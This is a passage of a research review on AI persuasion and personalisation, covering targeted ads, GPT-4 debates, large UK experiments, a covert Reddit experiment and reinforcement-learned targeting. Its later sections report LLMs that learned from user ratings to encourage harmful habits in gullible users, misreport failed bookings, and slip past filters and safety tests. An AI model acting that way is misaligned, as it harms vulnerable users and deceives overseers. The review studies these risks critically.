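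Unlike these experiments, a 2024 study by Hackenburg and Margetts compared political messages that GPT-4 wrote with and without information about the reader. Noels and colleagues report that the messages were broadly persuasive, but that the targeted ones were not necessarily more effective than high-quality generic ones. This is strong evidence against a large benefit from giving an LLM a list of personal facts, but weaker evidence against matching in general. GPT-4 had to predict which argument would suit each person, whereas Tappin and colleagues had tested which advertisements worked on whom.

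More recent advertising research has found similar results. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed each of 400 Americans one of four advertisements for an invented phone. A human or GPT-3.5 had written each advertisement to appeal to people high in either openness or neuroticism. Among those who saw GPT-3.5's openness advertisement, people high in openness rated the phone 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.71 for other people. Its neuroticism advertisement did no better with its intended audience, as people high in neuroticism rated the phone 3.84, compared with 4.00 for other people.

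These figures compare different people looking at the same advertisement. People who are open to new experiences may like new phones more, whatever the advertisement. When participants later saw all four versions side by side, they chose one of the two openness advertisements 58% of the time, which suggests that those two had broad appeal.

Meguellati and colleagues' second study used newer models and compared general-purpose advertisements instead of personalised ones. Of the 800 participants, 59% preferred the AI version to the human one. The study measured preference, not sales, and the AI advertisements also had different pictures. But the result suggests a difficulty for matching, because if LLMs get better at writing for everybody, a tailored message will have to outperform a stronger generic one.

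### The penalty for a wrong match

A system that relies on inferred traits will sometimes send people messages tailored to traits they don't have. Caffier and colleagues measured the effect of such mismatches in two preregistered experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short social media posts asking for donations to six cancer research charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and human writers wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one personalised post and one falsely personalised post.

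The personalised posts matched the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. The falsely personalised ones matched someone who differed on all four, so an older, right-wing, religious man would see a post written for a young, left-wing, non-religious woman. Participants rated the posts, could like or dislike them, and divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

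False personalisation lowered the AI posts' ratings. In the second experiment, participants rated the persuasiveness of these posts at 4.55 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.94 for the generic posts and 4.93 for the correctly personalised ones. They also liked the falsely personalised posts least. The first experiment had the same pattern. False personalisation did not significantly change the ratings of human-written posts in either experiment. One possible explanation is that GPT-4.5 followed the profiles more closely than the human writers did, which would have made its mistakes more obvious.

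The effect on how much money people gave was less clear. In the first experiment, none of the differences between the three kinds of post was significant when Caffier and colleagues looked at AI and human posts separately. In the second, the average personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus, the generic post 11.1% and the falsely personalised post 11.0%.

The two measures therefore lead to opposite advice. A charity that goes by the ratings of AI posts should never personalise, because a correct match gains nothing and a wrong one loses 0.39 points. If it goes by donations, it should nearly always personalise, because a correct match gains 2.6 percentage points and a wrong one loses almost nothing. Caffier and colleagues recommend generic messages when the data are unreliable, which is sensible if the charity cares about its reputation as well as its immediate income.

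The false profiles were also much worse than an ordinary system's mistakes. Suppose a system infers each of the four characteristics correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would get the whole profile right for only 41% of people, but all four characteristics wrong for only about one person in 600. Most of its inaccurate profiles would be partly right, with the correct age and politics but the wrong religion, for example. The experiments did not test how people respond to partly right profiles.

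### Why the results conflict

The results conflict in large part because the studies use different comparisons. The strongest results, including the 50% increase in purchases, come from comparing matched messages with mismatched ones. Results are weaker or less consistent when the alternative is a competent generic message. Meguellati and colleagues cite work by Argyle and colleagues in which personalisation improved only modestly on a well-written generic message. Personalisation seems to beat the best single message in some cases, as Tappin and colleagues found, but not in others.

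Matching improves people's ratings of a message more reliably than it changes what they think or do. In Matz and colleagues' preregistered study, it raised ratings but not the amounts people would pay. Among Caffier's participants, ratings of a post correlated with donations at only 0.34 and 0.38. A person can recognise that a message is aimed at someone like them, and even enjoy it, without finding a new reason to act. Clicks don't reliably indicate purchases either, since matching increased purchases from the beauty retailer without increasing clicks.

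Differences in topic may explain some of the remaining variation in results, but the evidence for this is weak. Matching might work better in advertising than in politics because a one-line advertisement contains little except its tone, and matching can change that. A phone or a crossword app, for example, can be sold as exciting or relaxing. A policy argument also contains facts and reasons that may persuade many kinds of people. But in the preregistered study by Matz and colleagues, matching improved the same 320 people's ratings of a phone advertisement and a climate speech about equally (standardised effects of 0.25 and 0.23). The study matched the advertisement to extraversion and the speech to political ideology, so topic was not the only difference between them.

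The charity experiments show how much study design can affect the conclusion. Participants could keep a fixed bonus or divide it among charities whose posts appeared on a single page, so a personalised post could gain money at another charity's expense without making anyone more generous. Few people had a reason to oppose cancer research. In the second experiment, 77% of participants gave something, and the other 23% kept the whole bonus after seeing all six posts, including two written for people like them.

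## Tailoring arguments during a conversation

A chatbot can tailor its arguments to a profile supplied in advance, such as the person's age and politics, or to what the person says during the conversation. In the second case, the person can tell the chatbot what matters to them, which the writer of a single message would have to guess. Experiments on personalisation usually test only the effect of the profile, because the chatbot in the comparison group also answers people's objections.

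### Why a profile may add little

Suppose 100 people oppose a wind farm. Noise is the main worry for 50 of them, house prices for 30 and birds for 20. A campaign with no personal data sends everyone a leaflet about noise, which addresses the main worry of 50 people. With profiles, the campaign chooses a leaflet for each person and addresses the main worry of 65, which is 15 more.

Now suppose a chatbot replaces the leaflet, and 80 of the 100 people mention their main worry in their first reply. The chatbot can address those 80 people's worries without profiles. It has to guess the main worry of the other 20, and if they resemble everybody else, it guesses right for 10 of them without profiles and 13 with profiles. The totals are 90 and 93, so the same profiles now help with only three people.

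Profiles would be more useful if many people hid their real reasons, as someone determined to resist might. They could also improve the chatbot's first message, which matters if people are likely to leave early. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, published in March 2025, suggested that personalisation might help more in a long exchange than in a single message. A long exchange gives a chatbot more chances to use what it knows, but only experiments can show whether personalisation helps more there.

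### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 short online debates involving 900 Americans. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant on one of 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, with sides assigned at random. Over about ten minutes, each side wrote an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

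In half of the conditions, the opponent could see six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table shows how each of the four resulting kinds of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
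|---|---|---|
| Human without data | (baseline) | |
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only GPT-4 with data differed clearly from the baseline. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81.2% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. If half the people who debated a human finished above some point on the agreement scale, their odds of doing so were 1. Raising the odds to 1.812 raises the share to 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4%. Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than a human without data 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive.

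The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with the data to a human without it, so it doesn't show how much the data added. That requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but the calculation was wrong. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold. They now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation gave GPT-4 an additional advantage.

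The result doesn't show that the data were useless either. Each GPT-4 group had only 150 people, and the interval includes effects that would matter a great deal. The corrected article still says that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. A direct test of that claim would compare how much the data helped GPT-4 with how much they helped human debaters. Based on the published intervals, that difference is borderline significant (P is about 0.05). The human debaters also had to read and use the profile while being timed.

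Some later papers have misreported the study. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) described the 81.2% as an increase in the probability of persuasion "with personalization" and used it to calculate their sample size. They converted the odds to a standardised effect with the formula d = ln(1.812) × √3 ÷ π, which gives 0.33. The 48.7% increase from personal data would have given 0.22, which takes more than twice as many participants to detect. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) gives the 81.2% without naming the comparison group, so a reader could easily attribute the whole increase to personal data.

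*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) avoids this problem by entering GPT-4 with data and GPT-4 without data as separate results. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans. Only one of the 12 estimates involved personalisation, so the analysis can't isolate its effect. The literature search also ended in May 2025, before Hackenburg and colleagues found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters.

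The debates are also a poor test of whether GPT-4 can overcome resistance. The researchers assigned sides regardless of what people believed, so some participants who moved towards GPT-4's side were returning to their own opinion. In the other three conditions, people tended to move towards the side they had just argued, so part of GPT-4's advantage over human opponents came from avoiding this shift. On the ten questions where opinions were strongest, the estimated advantage of GPT-4 with data over a human without data was 64.2%, but chance could explain it.

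How GPT-4 used the data is unclear. Its writing style was much the same with or without the data, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages, so it had little chance to learn about its opponent. A profile should be more useful in such a short exchange than in a longer one.

### Three ways of using personal data

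*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three much larger experiments that allowed longer conversations. In them, 19 LLMs tried to persuade UK adults on 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants included control groups who had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations could end after two turns, but on average they lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

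The researchers tried three methods of personalisation, which they describe in more detail in the preprint.

1. *Adding information to the instructions.* The LLM received the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it.
2. *Training on personal data.* The researchers trained LLMs on earlier persuasive conversations. In about half of them, the training data included the participant's rating, explanation and nine further details.
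3. *Choosing among replies.* A second model, called a reward model, learned from past conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the LLM drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted score. For some participants, the reward model also received their personal details.

The nine details were age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the initial attitude and how important the issue was to the participant. This profile was much better suited to predicting resistance than the six facts in the GPT-4 debates. Trust in LLMs, for example, was the strongest predictor of reported opinion change in Carrillo and colleagues' study.

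Even so, personalisation added only 0.43 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved people by 8.5 points, so the gain was about 5% of the effect. No single method in any of the experiments added more than one point. Other changes usually mattered more:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Personal data, all methods combined | 0.43 pp |
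| Reward model, LLMs already trained by their developers | 0.63 pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 pp |
| Telling the LLM to use facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
| Reward model, open-source LLMs | 2.32 pp |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 pp |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 pp |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference between them to post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main collection of text. They also count the reward model as a form of post-training.

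The result fits the wind farm example. Participants' explanations of their views were probably the most useful part of their profiles, and many participants would have repeated them in the conversation anyway. The experiments don't prove this, because they didn't measure how much people revealed. They also don't show whether years of private chat history, which is closer to what Amodei fears, would help more than a short questionnaire.

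Conversations were more persuasive than written messages, but answering objections may not be the only reason. A seven-turn conversation also takes longer and can contain many more arguments than a 200-word message. A cleaner test would give some people replies written to answer someone else's objections, keeping the length and number of facts the same.

Two of the strategies in the experiments required more attention to the listener. In "deep canvassing", the LLM first drew out the person's views at length, and in "moral reframing" it linked its position to the person's values. Both were less persuasive than simply telling the LLM to be as persuasive as it could. Listening may have left the LLM fewer turns for arguments.

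The number of factual claims predicted persuasion much better. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's own account of the research, suggests that an LLM asked for so many facts may run out of reliable ones.

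False claims don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one LLM to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. If the number of claims matters most, a chatbot can use the same method to persuade many different people, and personal data would help it less.

The researchers also used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the LLM, its training, its instructions and whether it had personal data. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.5. An LLM can therefore shift opponents a long way in one conversation. However, opponents have more room to move on the scale, and people who disagree with a statement don't necessarily resist arguments for it.

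### Smaller and newer experiments

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) examined both kinds of tailoring in two studies on controversial American issues. Some participants received customised messages, and others had an interactive exchange meant to make them think harder about the subject. Neither approach was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result for customised messages agrees with the much larger British experiments, but the result for interaction does not. The British researchers note that the earlier work was smaller, and a small study could easily miss a difference of three points.

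Results from newer LLMs complicate the finding about facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments that tested seven LLMs with 19,145 people. The issues were a $15 federal minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. On immigration, the experiment directly compared a conversation with an LLM to a campaign video. The conversation raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5.

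In the second experiment, the chatbot always argued against the view the participant had just stated. The table shows how many percentage points each LLM added to the share of people who took its side, with and without the instruction to use facts that had worked best in Britain.

| LLM | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
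| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

The instruction nearly halved GPT-5's effect and had also weakened GPT-4.1's in the first experiment, so more facts don't always make a chatbot more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues then had an LLM read 4,790 of the conversations and rate the chatbot from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. These included asking about the person's situation or priorities and responding directly to what the person had said. For each extra point on either of these two ratings, people moved about 0.08 points further on a five-point attitude scale. Urging the person to act, for example by signing a petition, had a much stronger association with movement (0.38 points). Rebutting and challenging the person was associated with less movement (−0.33 points), and citing sources and numbers had no detectable association.

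These results are correlations, because nobody randomly assigned the strategies. A chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the person has already been persuaded, and it may argue harder because the person is resisting. Someone who is open to persuasion may also explain their views more fully, which gives the chatbot more to respond to.

GPT-5's ratings are a reason to doubt that responding to people's claims explains its success. Its rating for responding to claims was 4.15 when it was told only to persuade and 4.12 when it was told to use facts, even though its persuasive effect differed so much between the two conditions. It asked more questions about people when told only to persuade (4.04 compared with 2.81), but it also more often urged them to act and hedged its arguments less. Researchers would have to assign each strategy at random to separate these explanations.

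### Heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot could also respond to signals that people don't mean to send. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participants had chosen beforehand. In two of the conversations, the LLM received the measurements after each turn. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

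People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it had the measurements (53%) and in 12 of 46 when it didn't (26%). The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. In the first two conversations, before people knew about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot more persuasive when it had the measurements (3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33 without them).

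But in the conversations with measurements, the researchers also told the LLM to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its arguments. It received none of these instructions in the conversations without measurements. The difference could come from the measurements, the instructions or both, so the effect of the measurements alone is unknown.

Wei and colleagues tested the measurements and the instruction to use them separately in a small preliminary test, but only to see whether the LLM's replies looked different. Four judges saw signs that the LLM had adapted to the person's emotion in 99.6% of judgements when it had both the measurements and the instruction, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and 2.8% when it had only the measurements. The LLM therefore used the measurements, but the test doesn't show that it read people's emotions correctly or that the adapted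 replies were more persuasive.

In the adapted conversations, the chatbot also used question marks in fewer of its replies (about 68%, compared with 92% in the other conversations), so it may have been more persuasive because it made more statements. Researchers could test whether the measurements mattered by keeping the instructions the same and sometimes giving the LLM another person's measurements. If people were persuaded just as much in those conversations, using their own measurements would have made no difference.

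### The experiment on Reddit

Participants in all these studies had agreed to take part in research, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. From late 2024 to early 2025, they used LLMs to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their view.

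The experiment had three versions of the AI commenter. A generic version received only the post. A personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another LLM had inferred from their posting history. The third version used an LLM trained on comments that had earned deltas.

The researchers' draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?*, gives these success rates:

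| Commenter | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with inferred personal attributes | 18% |
| Generic AI | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users of the forum | about 3% |

The personalised and generic versions differed by one point, well within what chance could produce. This agrees with the British experiments, although the profiles here came from people's public posts, as a real persuader's might. The inferences in those profiles may have contained errors, and the generic version was already based on the post, which gave the person's view and reasons.

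The comparison with human users is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and human comments vary greatly in length and effort. People who post on the forum have also invited others to change their minds, and awarding a delta doesn't show that the change lasted.

Some of the AI accounts used false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Such claims can make a comment more persuasive, so the success rates don't measure only the strength of the arguments. Using these identities was manipulation because readers can't properly weigh testimony from someone who doesn't exist.

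The forum's users had not consented, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only after they had collected the data, and the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Reddit condemned the experiment and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish the results formally. The draft is useful evidence about tailoring in ordinary online discussions, but it never went through the checks that exposed the error in the GPT-4 debates.

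### Do language models plan around the listener's mind?

A skilled persuader might work out what someone knows and wants, then use that to choose what to say next. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires "theory of mind". A chatbot can answer a stated objection without this ability, which becomes more important when the person hasn't said what the problem is.

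Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of tailoring with a game called MindGames, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* The persuader chose which facts to reveal to get a target to pick a particular proposal. The right facts depended on what the target already knew and what it valued. When persuaders had to discover this, people outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview by 11%, and o1-preview often failed to ask the necessary questions. When the researchers supplied the target's preferences, o1-preview did better than people.

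The game's target was a computer program that responded only to the relevant facts, so a persuader who didn't know its preferences could hardly succeed. Real people may respond to a confident tone, a good story or a fact that the persuader didn't know would matter to them. This may explain why profiles had only a tiny benefit in the British experiments.

The same group examined this difference in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). When trying to persuade a program that made only rational inferences, LLMs again did very well if they had information about its knowledge and values, but worse than chance if they had to find it out themselves. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. But when the targets were people, the LLMs outperformed human persuaders in both cases, including in an experiment that measured changes in the targets' real beliefs.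 The LLMs could therefore persuade people without first working out what those people knew and valued.

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained a small LLM to tailor its arguments to its opponent's likely objections. The LLM lists possible objections to its position, a separate classifier estimates how strongly the opponent holds each one, and the LLM learns by trial and error to use these estimates. The system was more persuasive than much larger LLMs, including GPT-4o, with a relative gain of 39.4%. But the opponents were also LLMs, which may change their stated positions for reasons that wouldn't move a person.

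Today's LLMs are considerably more capable than o1-preview and may be better at finding out what a listener thinks. This might make little difference with people who state their objections openly. It would matter more with the 20 people in the wind farm example who never mention their main worry, because a chatbot would have to guess what it is unless it asked.

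## Systems that learn from feedback whom to target

A chatbot that can't tell what its listeners are thinking can still learn to treat them differently by trial and error. With enough listeners, it can do this without a theory of psychology or an instruction to manipulate anyone. It needs a set of actions to choose from, some information about each person and a measure of success. After each response, it updates its estimates of which actions work on which people, then chooses again. If flattery gets better results from some people than from others, the system will come to flatter those people more.

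### Contextual bandits

The simplest system of this kind is a contextual bandit, a rule that learns by trial and error which option works for which kind of person. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler with several machines must find out which pays best without wasting too much money on the others. The "context" is the information the system has about the person.

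In an invented example, a charity's website can show visitors one of two appeals. One says that experts recommend the charity, and the other says that thousands of people have already given. The system knows only whether a visitor is using a phone or a computer. It begins by choosing at random, and after 200 visitors it has these results:

| Visitor | Gave after the expert appeal | Gave after the popularity appeal |
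|---|---|---|
| On a phone | 7 of 50 (14%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| On a computer | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The system will now mostly show the popularity appeal on phones and the expert appeal on computers. If the rates are accurate and half the visitors use phones, 27% of visitors will give, compared with 22% if everyone saw the expert appeal. The system chooses between the appeals without any explanation of why phone and computer users respond differently.

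But the rates may not be accurate, since the difference between 12 donations and 7 could easily be luck. The system therefore has to keep testing the appeal that seems worse. One common method keeps a range of plausible success rates for each appeal, draws a number at random from each range, and shows the appeal with the highest number. An appeal with few trials has a wide range, so the system still shows it some of the time. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow and the system shows the better appeal nearly every time.

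### Persuasion profiles

Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, used this method to build a persuasion profile for each user, a set of estimates of how well different tactics work on that person. The system based these profiles on users' behaviour, whereas Kaptein's snacking trial had relied on a questionnaire.

A new user has no history, so the system starts from what worked on others and gradually gives more weight to the user's own responses:

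estimated success rate = (k + Mμ) ÷ (n + M)

Here n is the number of times the person has received a tactic, k is the number of times it worked, μ is its average success rate among other people, and M sets how much that average counts. Suppose appeals to authority work 70% of the time in general but have worked on one person 3 times out of 10. If M is 10, the estimate for that person is (3 + 7) ÷ 20, or 50%. After 30 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate would be 34%.

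Kaptein and van Halteren tested the system in the first half of 2011 on 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service. The users wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Those who forgot received an email after three days and another after six. The service randomly assigned each user to one of four kinds of reminder. An email counted as a success if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

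| Reminder | Success rate | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard email with no added tactic | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Appeal to authority, the favourite in an earlier survey | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Tactic chosen at random | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Tactic chosen from the user's profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The standard email had the highest success rate, although chance could explain the differences in both columns. The evidence for profiles comes from a more complicated analysis, which found that success fell more slowly over repeated reminders with profiles than with the standard email or the appeal to authority. But the decline was not significantly slower than with randomly chosen tactics (P = 0.13), and that is the comparison that isolates the value of learning. Users received only about nine reminders each on average, so the system had little to learn from.

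The system also counted every upload made promptly after a reminder as a success, even if the user would have uploaded anyway. An uplift model would have needed a comparison group that got no reminder. The trial provides almost no evidence about people who keep ignoring reminders. Anyone who ignored two in a row got no more until they uploaded again, and the analysis included only users who had received at least three, so all of them had uploaded at least once after their first reminder.

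### Steering people in simple games

A system can also be trained on a model of people before it interacts with real people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this in three steps.

1. They recorded people playing a simple game and trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far.
2. They trained a second system, the adversary, by trial and error against this simulated player. The adversary scored points whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted.
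3. They set the adversary against new people recruited online.

| Game | People in the training data | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Players chose the target square 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 without the adversary |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 and 155 | The adversary earned more, or made earnings more equal, depending on its goal |

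In the first game, players chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. A player with no preference would choose each square half the time. The adversary assigned rewards to the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. When a player strayed from the target, the adversary briefly made the target pay more often.

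In the second game, players had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back for another, rarer one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes and had no data on how the player was responding. The two extra errors therefore show that it found a weakness common to most players, and are not evidence that it tailored the order to individuals.

In each of the third game's ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and could invest some with a partner. The invested amount tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary playing the partner, trained to maximise its own earnings, returned a lot in the early rounds, then sharply less, and nothing in the last. It learned to build trust and then exploit it without being programmed to. A second adversary, trained to make the earnings equal, used the same method for a benign purpose.

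In other work on the squares game, a rule designed by hand did about as well as Dezfouli's trained adversary. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition to design the most effective way of allocating the rewards. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their entry beat all the others, with players choosing the target 69.8% of the time. They worked from a hunch that people like regularity. Their rule rewarded players in a regular pattern while they kept choosing the target square, and broke the pattern when they chose differently. Learning from data can replace a psychological theory, but it had no clear advantage over a good one in this game.

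According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account of the same entry, the team's best fixed schedule reached about 64% without reacting to the player. Treating everyone alike therefore produced 14 of the roughly 20 percentage points above an even split. The adaptive rule's effect also varied widely, and some players developed only a weak preference. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly earned more, averaging 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

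Influencing choices in these games is very different from changing convictions. Players have no principled attachment to either square and lose nothing by switching. The adversary also controlled the rewards, while a persuader can usually only talk about them. It had 48,400 examples of the exact behaviour it had to predict, from 484 players making 100 choices each. Few persuaders have comparable data on beliefs about abortion or immigration, and a person's response to an argument is much harder to record than a click on a square.

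### Language models trained on approval

Companies that run chatbots have many responses to learn from, because users can rate replies with a thumbs up or down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what an LLM might learn from such ratings. They started with a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another LLM played the users and rated the model's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process.

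They did this in four settings, first with users who would all reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the LLM learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a harmful habit, such as gambling | Approval of the habit | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Asking whether to try something risky | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
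| Discussing politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also developed it.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and the rest preferred sound advice. The LLM also received notes on each user, implying that the gameable ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others made up their own minds. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the LLM learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

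Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and a harmful reply gains one point with them and loses one with anybody else, while a proper reply scores zero. If the LLM can't tell users apart, a harmful reply scores 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average, so training will suppress it. If the LLM can identify the 2%, harmful replies to them gain a point every time, so training will reinforce those replies.

However, when only 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else before harmful replies to users with the cue gain points overall. If a cue appeared in 90% of gameable users and 10% of others, a group of 1,000 users would include 18 gameable people and 98 others with the cue, and harmful replies to all of them would lose 80 points overall. The notes in the 2% experiment were probably distinctive enough, but the inferred traits of real users seldom would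 be.

The cue can also be arbitrary. In further tests, apparently with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues replaced the notes about gullibility with signs of a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The LLM learned to target gameable users even faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. It could also identify them through conversation alone, but with many mistakes. When the opening messages were identical and only the user's later replies could distinguish the groups, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

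### Why checks can miss it

Average ratings don't reveal this behaviour, because the gameable users are pleased and everyone else gets normal service. Reading a sample of conversations may also miss it. If an LLM misbehaves with only 2% of users, an inspector who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

Standard tests have a worse problem, because their questions may not contain the cue. Williams and colleagues gave their models two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse than the original model. On these tests, the model trained with 2% gameable users was indistinguishable from the original.

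The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data, as much as three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

The second was to have another LLM, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, including one that gave the filter a set of written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was reliable. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the LLM from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the LLM learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter missed much of this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't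 see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

A developer could also ask the model to write out its reasoning before it replies. In these tests, the reasoning often described manipulating or deceiving the user, nearly always for the user's supposed benefit. Reading it would help an inspector spot manipulation, but the researchers used an extreme prompt to obtain it, and such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

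### From simulated users to real ones

The experiments show what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies and the LLM can recognise those users. They can't show how many such people exist, because the researchers wrote the gameable users' preferences into the simulation. In the simulation, the booking tool failed every time, and risky actions always turned out well in the short term. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and longer ones of up to ten steps made the training unstable without producing noticeably more harm. Real users might later regret the advice, complain or leave.

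Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led LLMs to mislead the real people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. This supports the general mechanism, but paid checkers are usually anonymous to the model, so it can learn only tricks that work on checkers in general.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many deployed models on new batches of user feedback, and cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy as a sign of the risks. The disclosure makes the first half of Williams's account, in which approval becomes the goal, more plausible. But it isn't evidence that models single out vulnerable users, which is a more complex fault than flattering users in general.

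It would be better to test for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the UK, the US and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Such tests could catch behaviour that a sycophancy test misses, but only if the participants include the kind of people a model has learned to target.

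### Strategies learned on other language models

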